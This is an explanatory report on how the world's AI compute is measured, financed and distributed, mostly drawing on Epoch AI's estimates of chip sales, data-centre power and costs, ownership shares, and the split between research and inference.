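# The growth of the world's AI compute and the financing of its data centres

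## What AI compute is, how it is counted and what it costs

AI compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that AI models require. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections between them.

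Compute has two main uses, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, for paying users or for the developer's own experiments. Spending on chips and the buildings and power equipment they need is counted as capital expenditure (capex), which means spending on long-lived assets.

Most chip companies do not disclose how many AI chips they sell. The fullest public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps open databases on the industry. It estimates that the chip designers it tracks had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

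### From chip designer to AI developer

Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. Nearly all designers send their blueprints to TSMC, which makes the processors mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC then packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, costly type that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC and the memory makers rely on specialised equipment. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex machine, which prints the finest features onto silicon. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Google works with TSMC through the chip company Broadcom, which turns Google's architecture into a physical design, places the orders and sells the finished TPUs to Google.

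Servers combine AI chips with ordinary processors, storage and networking. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a standard design from its Blackwell generation, is a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the cabinet draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical cabinet in a data centre without AI chips. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators run liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips.

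The largest owners of data centres, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Younger companies such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, also buy chips in bulk, mainly to rent them out. Many developers of the best-known models own almost none of the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use part of the compute owned by their parent companies, which keep the rest for other products or for cloud customers. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, trains models in its own data centres and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

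The company that owns an AI chip is not always the one that uses it. A Trainium chip in Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, is listed under Amazon in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users. Adding the two tables together counts the chip twice.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them misleads. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), taking as its yardstick the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

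H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the speed of a single H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same figure. Nvidia's data sheet lists a figure twice as high because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that most AI work does not use, so Epoch AI halves it. "8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and large training runs. Using a different number of bits seldom changes how two chips compare, since halving the digits doubles the speed on most designs.

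A TPUv7, Google's chip of late 2025, performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore counts one million TPUv7s, for example, as 2.3 million H100e.

Converting to H100e can also make a large chip count much smaller. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's sales table lists 416,458 of Google's TPU v5e, a small, cheap chip designed for inference. Each counts as about 0.2 of an H100, so together they come to 82,702 H100e, with a 90 per cent range from 60,965 to 108,923. Nvidia sold an estimated 550,503 H100 and H200 chips in the same quarter. Google's chips were about three quarters as numerous as Nvidia's but had about 15 per cent of the computing power.

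H100e measures a chip's theoretical peak speed, but its useful output also depends on its memory, its links to other chips and how much it is used. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, yet it counts as exactly one H100e because its peak speed is the same. Memory often limits how many users a chip can serve, and the links between chips matter whenever a model is too big for one chip. Epoch AI has built a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, to account for memory and these links. The two measures can give very different growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold over one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e also doesn't account for how busy a chip is, so a chip that is idle half the day still counts in full.

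### Inferring chip numbers from Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia is the largest seller and the one whose accounts reveal most. Epoch AI works backwards from them in a few steps.

Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business, which Nvidia reports every quarter and splits into computing and networking. Computing brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI excludes networking and treats 95 to 99 per cent of computing revenue as hardware, because the rest comes from software and cloud rental.

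Next it divides that revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives said when they presented results. For example, they put sales of the new Blackwell generation at $11 billion for the quarter ending in January 2025.

Nvidia does not publish its chip prices, so Epoch AI estimates them from press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Its estimate for the main Blackwell chip of that period is $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing $11 billion by the middle of that range, about $37,000, gives roughly 300,000 chips. Finally, Epoch AI allocates the fiscal-quarter figures to calendar quarters and converts the chips into H100e.

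Price is the least certain of these inputs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a full GB200 cabinet costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Both figures include networking, which Nvidia reports separately, and may include money that goes to the companies that assemble the cabinet. Epoch AI's range reflects its judgement of how much to subtract for these.

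Huang has provided a rare check on the result by disclosing that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding shipments to China. His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 7 or 8 per cent too many Hoppers and 15 per cent too few Blackwells. These errors partly cancel, so the model's total of 6.84 million is close to Huang's 7 million.

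The agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence for Epoch AI's model than it seems, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's disclosure. Even with that adjustment, it allocates about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, while Huang gave $100 billion. Blackwell is a better test, and the model's error there is larger. Epoch AI may have credited Hopper with revenue that belonged to Blackwell, set the Blackwell price too high, or overlooked sales of cheaper and weaker Blackwell variants. Under either of the first two explanations, its estimate of total computing power is somewhat low, since a Blackwell is much faster than a Hopper.

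### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google does not publish its TPU sales, but they can be estimated largely from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said custom chips made up 65 to 70 per cent of that. Roughly $1 billion of the custom-chip revenue came from Meta, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then assumes Broadcom makes a gross margin of around 60 per cent, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm has put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50 per cent more chips for the same revenue.

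For Amazon there is no comparable revenue line, so Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from two campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, believed the campuses held about 1.3 million of the chips and guessed that this was around half of the total. They therefore estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was 1.8 times that figure, and even the low end of the range was well above it. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's number and lowered its estimate for the two campuses to about 1 million, or roughly 70% of the total. It still has no model for the newer Trainium3.

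Epoch AI's figures for Huawei rest on other analysts' estimates, which disagree by a factor of four. For 2025, SemiAnalysis expected about 805,000 Ascend chips, most of them the stronger 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, half of them 910Cs. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, though it may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, because its work is more detailed, and uses a figure of 800,000. Converting this to H100e requires another guess. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. The result for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range is too narrow given the evidence, because the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would come to only about 150,000 H100e even if they were all 910Cs. Epoch AI concedes in a note in the sales table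 that its intervals for Huawei's unit counts are "relatively unprincipled".

Epoch AI's count leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras, which it thinks make up less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. It also never subtracts retired chips, but this matters little while sales grow so fast, because chips from the past two years account for more of the total than all older chips. The delay between delivery and use matters more. The database records chips on delivery, but they may then wait for a building or a power connection. When Epoch AI estimates which chips are in a particular data centre, it assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and use.

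### IT power and facility power

Companies usually announce a data centre's size in megawatts or gigawatts instead of chips, and the same site can have two quite different power figures. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and power supplies.

A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, but a data centre needs more power than that to run it. Using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's draw by 1.53 to include the rest of the server and by 1.14 to include the switches and other machines that link servers, giving about 1,740 watts of IT power per chip. Cooling and losses multiply this by 1.4 at peak, bringing the total to about 2,440 watts. This last factor is called peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE). Epoch AI uses 1.2 for hyperscalers,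 whose buildings waste less power.

So a gigawatt of IT power can run about 570,000 such chips, and a gigawatt of facility power, with a peak PUE of 1.4, about 410,000. When "one gigawatt" is announced without specifying IT or facility power, it could mean either. Both are measures of capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

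Power is also what outsiders can most easily estimate. The cooling equipment of a modern AI data centre stands outdoors and is visible in satellite images, and Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of unit, its size and the number of fans to estimate how much heat a site can shed, which indicates its IT power and the likely number of chips. The estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of other available figures, after some tuning on those same cases. Misidentifying the type of equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

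### The cost of one gigawatt

A typical AI data centre with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The estimate is for a hypothetical site owned by an American hyperscaler, powered entirely by the grid and equipped only with GB200 NVL72 servers. About $26 billion of the upfront cost is for servers and networking, and the other $12 billion is for the building, land and electrical substations. The upfront cost per gigawatt of facility power is lower, typically $30 billion, because a gigawatt of facility power supports fewer servers.

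Epoch AI converts one-off spending into a yearly cost so that it can be compared with running costs. It multiplies each sum by a capital recovery factor, which is the fixed annual payment needed to repay one dollar of capital and its financing cost over the asset's life. For a cost of capital r and a life of n years, the factor is r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1). Servers wear out or become outdated sooner than buildings, so their factor is higher.

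| | Up front | Recovery factor | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | 0.24 | $6.2 billion |
| Building, land, substations | $12 billion | 0.13 | $1.6 billion |
| Operation | – | – | $0.9 billion |

The last column adds up to $8.7 billion, while Epoch AI's own total is $8.5 billion. The difference comes from rounding and a separate treatment of land. Servers, excluding networking, make up about 60 per cent of this total cost of ownership.

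Electricity is a small part of the annual cost. Epoch AI assumes that the computers draw 71 per cent of their capacity on average, that cooling and losses add 14 per cent over the year, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, so doubling its price would raise the annual cost by only 7 per cent. The working life of the servers matters far more, since the annual cost falls from about $13 billion if they last three years to $7 billion if they last seven.

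Other estimates of the up-front cost run from slightly lower to much higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates of about $35 billion per gigawatt from Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia is probably looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips. SiliconANGLE reported that when Huang was asked in August 2026 where Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt was going, he answered "higher" and recalled that general-purpose computing used to cost $3 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI instead assumes that cost per watt stays constant, because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. If construction still costs $12 billion, the cost of servers and networking would have to rise by nearly half for the total to reach $50 billion. Prices per cabinet are rising, and HSBC estimates that a GB300 cabinet costs about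 15 per cent more than its predecessor, the GB200. But this raises the cost per gigawatt only if the price of a cabinet rises faster than its power consumption.

Companies that design their own chips may pay well under $38 billion. Epoch AI's table lists an H100 at $25,000 and 700 watts, or about $36 per watt, and Amazon's Trainium2 at $4,000 and 500 watts, or $8 per watt. Epoch AI applies the same cost per gigawatt whatever chips a site contains, so it probably overstates what Amazon pays to fill a data centre with Trainium.

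## The size of the world's stock, its growth and its owners

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By autumn 2026 the total was probably about twice that. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip designers' shipments, puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e. If sales then grew at 2.5× a year, the rate Epoch AI has found since 2024, customers bought another 22 million H100e between January and September 2026, for a total of about 42 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that growth to the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 also gives about 42 million. Both calculations depend on the same sales estimates, so their agreement doesn't show that those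 estimates are right.

The number of physical chips happens to be close to the number of H100e. The January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales table lists about 19 million chips sold from 2022 to September 2025, with a combined computing power of 16.5 million H100e. The many less powerful chips, such as Google's TPU v5e at a fifth of an H100, roughly offset Nvidia's Blackwells, which each count as two and a half H100s. That edition still used the Trainium2 count that Amazon's disclosure later showed to be too high.

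The power figure is rougher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that the chips in its total, then just over 15 million H100e, would alone draw over 10 gigawatts at full load. At the same ratio, the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would need about 13 gigawatts. A data centre typically needs about twice the power of its chips, which brings the total to about 26 gigawatts. Recent chips need 400 to 550 watts per H100e, so the 22 million added since then would raise the total to nearly 50 gigawatts, assuming that every chip is installed and running at full load.

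### How far off the total could be

Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for a single chip model in a single quarter mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. They are narrower for Nvidia's main products. The sales table gives 1.37 million H100e for the GB300 in the third quarter of 2025, with an interval of 1.16 million to 1.61 million. The interval for Google's new TPUv7 in the same quarter is wider, with an upper limit more than three times the lower one.

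Some of these errors cancel out in the total, but an error in Nvidia's prices affects many rows at once. Epoch AI's model put Nvidia's shipments a net 0.85 million H100e below those Huang disclosed, a gap of about 5 per cent of the world total at the time. No comparable check exists for Google's chips, the second-largest group.

The delay between sale and operation makes a bigger difference. If chips take one quarter to go into service, the compute running at the end of 2025 was what designers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a two-quarter delay, it was about 12 million. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took around three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before any cloud company receives them, so the full delay can be longer than the installation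 time. The gap between compute sold and compute running widens when sales grow fast. Of the 42 million H100e that designers had probably sold by September 2026, about 33 million would have been running with a one-quarter delay and 26 million with a two-quarter delay.

### Why the doubling time went from seven months to nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. In October it gave 2.5× a year since 2024. The time that a quantity takes to double, in months, follows from its yearly growth factor g:

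T = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

A stock that grows 3.3-fold a year doubles every 7.0 months (12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.194). At 2.5-fold a year, it doubles every 9.1 months (12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916).

Both estimates describe growth in the H100e sold per quarter, although the January page presents its rate as growth in total capacity. They differ mainly in their starting dates. The January fit includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and the arrival of the H100 pushed quarterly additions up roughly sixfold in a year. Sales in the table rise from about 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 to 534,000 in the fourth. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they rise from 925,000 to 3.9 million, or 2.6× a year. The slower rate was therefore already present in the January data, and the longer doubling time is not evidence of a slowdown during 2026.

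A change in coverage may also have made the earlier rate slightly too high. The table's figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024 and account for about 230,000 of the 925,000 H100e in that year's first quarter. Part of the jump from the previous quarter therefore comes from counting more companies. Epoch AI thinks the effect on its growth rate is minimal.

Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. It could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, by the end of its quarter in July 2026. A single designer's sales can be very uneven. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, while Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was already close to 1 million. Growth of 2.5× a year is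 not unusually slow by longer-term standards. An older Epoch AI series, covering only Nvidia, shows computing power growing about 2.3× a year since 2019.

### From yearly additions to the stock

The stock can grow faster than yearly additions do. Its growth factor over a year is 1 plus the ratio of that year's additions to the stock at the start. In 2025 the stock roughly tripled to 20 million H100e, so it began the year at about 6.7 million and gained about 13.3 million. Additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, so 2024 additions were about 4.9 million. The last two rows of this table show the result if additions kept growing at 2.5× a year.

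| | Added in the year (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | about 4× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026, if additions grow 2.5× | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027, if additions grow 2.5× | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |

After the surge of 2023, sales were high relative to the small existing stock, so for a while the stock grew faster than the additions to it. If additions grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth factor falls towards theirs. A decline from 3.0× to 2.7× would therefore not mean that the build-out was slowing.

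### More money, more chips and better chips

Growth in compute sold can be split in two ways. It is the growth in the number of chips multiplied by the growth in power per chip, and also the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in power per dollar. Nvidia's rows in the January sales table allow both calculations for the first three quarters of 2024 and 2025:

| Nvidia, January to September | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
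|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.6 million | 3.3 million | 1.25× |
| H100e | 2.1 million | 6.0 million | 2.9× |
| Spending, at Epoch AI's prices | $57 billion | $104 billion | 1.8× |
| H100e per chip | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3× |
| H100e per $1 million | 36 | 57 | 1.6× |

Nvidia sold a quarter more chips, but the average chip was 2.3 times as powerful because Blackwells had largely replaced Hoppers. The 2024 average is below one H100 because many of that year's chips were H20s, a weakened version for China that counts as about 0.15 of an H100. Customers also paid nearly 50% more per chip, so computing power per dollar rose less than power per chip.

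Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar across 24 chip models from several designers has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a range of 36 to 66 per cent. It grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell. Spending on these chips, in constant dollars, roughly tripled from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024, then rose 63 per cent to $196 billion in 2025. Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in computing capacity in 2024, while better chips contributed at least as much as spending in 2025.

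By this measure, chips bought in 2025 gave 1.91 times the performance per dollar of those bought in 2024, compared with 1.6 times in Nvidia's H100e figures. The two measures differ on the GB300. In the sales table, it has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but a higher price, so it offers fewer H100e per dollar. Epoch AI's price study rates it about a third better value than the GB200. That study multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, and apparently counts the GB300's faster 4-bit mode. Only developers who run models in 4-bit numbers get that benefit.

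Future growth depends on spending and on chip performance per dollar. The hyperscalers have been raising capital expenditure by about 70 per cent a year. Combined with a 49 per cent yearly gain in performance per dollar, this gives growth of about 2.5× a year (1.7 × 1.49), close to the observed growth in sales. If performance per dollar rose only 30 per cent a year, which Epoch AI describes as the historical rate, the same spending growth would give 2.2×. Capital expenditure also pays for buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses, so it is only an approximate guide to spending on chips.

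### Shares by chip designer

| Designer | H100e shipped, last quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These are Voronoi's figures, with the smaller shares calculated from its totals. Nvidia also accounted for over 60 per cent of the accumulated stock in Epoch AI's January estimate. Google's share of the H100e sold grew from about 14 per cent in 2024 to over a fifth by the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e. That would again be a little over a fifth of the world's sales if total sales had kept to their trend.

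Nvidia's chips accounted for a larger share of spending, about 80 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Part of the gap comes from Nvidia's high profit margin, which Google and Amazon don't pay on the chips they design themselves.

### Shares by owner

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An earlier version of the estimate put their share at about two-thirds. Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100e without allowing for any delay in deployment. Meta owned about 2.3 million. That leaves roughly 35 per cent of the world total for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined. Other owners have mostly Nvidia chips, and there is no full breakdown of who holds them. About 72 per cent of the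 compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

To estimate these shares, Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, then divides up Nvidia's sales. Nvidia doesn't disclose each customer's share, but it has repeatedly said that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to help split that half. For 2025 it estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for about 13 per cent, Amazon and Google for about 9 per cent each, and Oracle for 7 to 8 per cent. By these estimates Microsoft is Nvidia's biggest customer, but Google has the most compute in total because of its TPUs.

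The combined share is more certain than the individual companies' shares. Nvidia's statements limit what the total could be, but the analysts' estimates for each company mostly date from 2024 or January 2025, and Epoch AI calls its 2025 split "an exercise in reconciliation". Meta, for example, said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta has not confirmed whether it met its plan. Ownership will also become harder to infer from the type of chip, because Broadcom has begun selling TPUs directly to customers other than Google.

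### Use by the leading developers

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. The last column compares its central estimates with a world total of 16 million H100e in operation.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
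| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's compute from the electrical capacity the company has disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. SpaceX has the narrowest interval because most of its compute was in two large data centres whose capacity Epoch AI had measured. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders know roughly what the parent companies own but not how they divide it. OpenAI's central estimate is higher than DeepMind's, but their intervals overlap so much that either could have ranked first.

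The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of 16 million. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026, before it published these figures, that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute. However, their share would be 51 per cent if the deployment delay meant that only 12 million H100e were in operation. It would also pass half of 16 million if several of the five were near the top of their intervals.

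Much of the remaining compute belongs to the parent companies of two of these developers. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents it to other companies and runs Gemini, its own family of models, for business customers. Google's search, video and advertising products also use compute. Third-party estimates for mid-2025 assigned about half of Meta's compute to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users. These systems use much of the same technology as language models and need large numbers of chips.

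Other likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and researchers working on images, biology or robots. Some of the compute not counted in the five developers' totals also runs their models. When a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, for example, Microsoft supplies and controls the chips, so they don't count towards OpenAI's total. Epoch AI estimates that such use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might raise the developers' share by as much as 5 percentage points.

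### The largest data centres

Sales figures don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI also tracks individual data centres, which it finds through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research. It works out each site's size from building permits, company disclosures and the cooling equipment visible from above. It treats nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they are less than 10 kilometres apart.

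Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It has since grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. If these sites now hold about half of the world's compute, the world's AI data centres have a capacity of around 40 gigawatts. That is consistent with the estimate of nearly 50 gigawatts for all chips sold by September, since some of those chips were not yet in service.

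The five largest sites in late November 2026 were:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle ranks second of the five sites in electrical power but third in computing power. It runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and provides about 790 H100e per megawatt, while the other four sites provide between 1,140 and 1,240.

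The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's list of record holders starts with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024. The record then passed to Colossus 1 in Memphis, then to New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta, New Carlisle again and Prometheus, with Prometheus and New Carlisle trading the record in the first half of 2026. Over this period the record doubled about every seven months. The present size of Colossus 2, nearly twice the record of May 2026, fits that trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025.

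The record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3× a year. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or 3.3× a year, which implies that the largest sites have gained about 40 per cent more computing power per watt each year, mostly through newer chips. The biggest site's share of the world's operating compute has changed much less, from about 3 per cent in September 2024 (Colossus 1) to about 4 per cent now (Colossus 2).

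Construction schedules are a less reliable guide than the record so far. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 1 million H100e by October, but the November ranking has it at 770,000. A campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which the June schedule put at 990,000 by mid-November, is not among the five largest. But Abilene reached about a million on time, and Colossus 2 is well above the 1.1 million expected for July. The largest site on the schedule is Meta's Hyperion, which is due to reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. Even if Meta meets that date, the size of the largest site would double only about every ten months from its present level.

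## How compute is divided between research, training and serving users

AI developers use their compute for experiments, final training runs and running models for customers (inference). They use experiments to test ideas, such as a new mixture of training text, usually on models they never release. Final training runs produce the models they release.

Published figures usually combine experiments and final training runs as research and development (R&D). A developer can decide in advance how much compute to give R&D, but the compute it needs for serving users (inference) depends on how many customers it has and how much they use its models.

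### The split at OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese developers

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D had a larger share in 2024. Most of that year's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI has found the same pattern at other developers. The size of a released model's final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its developer used for research.

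For three other companies, Epoch AI has compared spending on the two kinds of compute. The last column is calculated from its figures.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

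The Anthropic figures are the least certain. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year. The site also reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent, which means serving customers cost the other 60 per cent, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treats that whole sum as inference compute. If some of it paid for other things, such as customer support, the inference figure is too high. The revenue figure was also a projection, although the year was nearly over. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, are much more certain because the companies published detailed accounts for their stock-market listings in January 2026.

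R&D took the largest share of compute at Z.ai, the company with the least revenue. Z.ai earned $27 million in six months, while MiniMax earned $53 million in nine. A company with less revenue would be expected to spend a larger share on R&D, because the cost of developing a model does not depend on how many people use it. Z.ai also lets anyone download some of its models, and it does not pay for inference when people run them on their own hardware.

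### Inference within research

Reinforcement learning, a widely used training method, makes the boundary between training and inference less clear. The model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The chips do the same work to generate these attempts as they do to answer customers, and the model may generate many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) on a long task before it receives a single score. Developers still count this as training because its purpose is to improve the model.

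Researchers also use finished models as assistants. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since it would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year, but it shows that inference is becoming a larger part of research.

The split between R&D and inference is based on whom the compute is for rather than what the chips are doing, so a developer that devotes half its compute to R&D may use well over half of its chips' time to generate text.

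### Why inference depends on memory

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in a "KV cache". During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the KV cache and the model's active weights (the parameters it uses for that token) from high-bandwidth memory. These reads take longer than the arithmetic, so the chips mostly wait for data.

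This sets a simple upper limit on speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of stored context)

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides figures for estimating how many tokens a second a GB200 NVL72 cabinet can generate with Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, which take up 16 gigabytes at half a byte each. A context of 8,000 tokens adds about 0.28 gigabytes. The cabinet can read 576 terabytes a second, so the limit is 576,000 ÷ 16.3, or about 35,000 tokens a second.

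No real system comes near that speed for one user. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with real tests, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, mostly from communication between chips and other overhead. That delay alone would limit a single user to less than 200 tokens a second.

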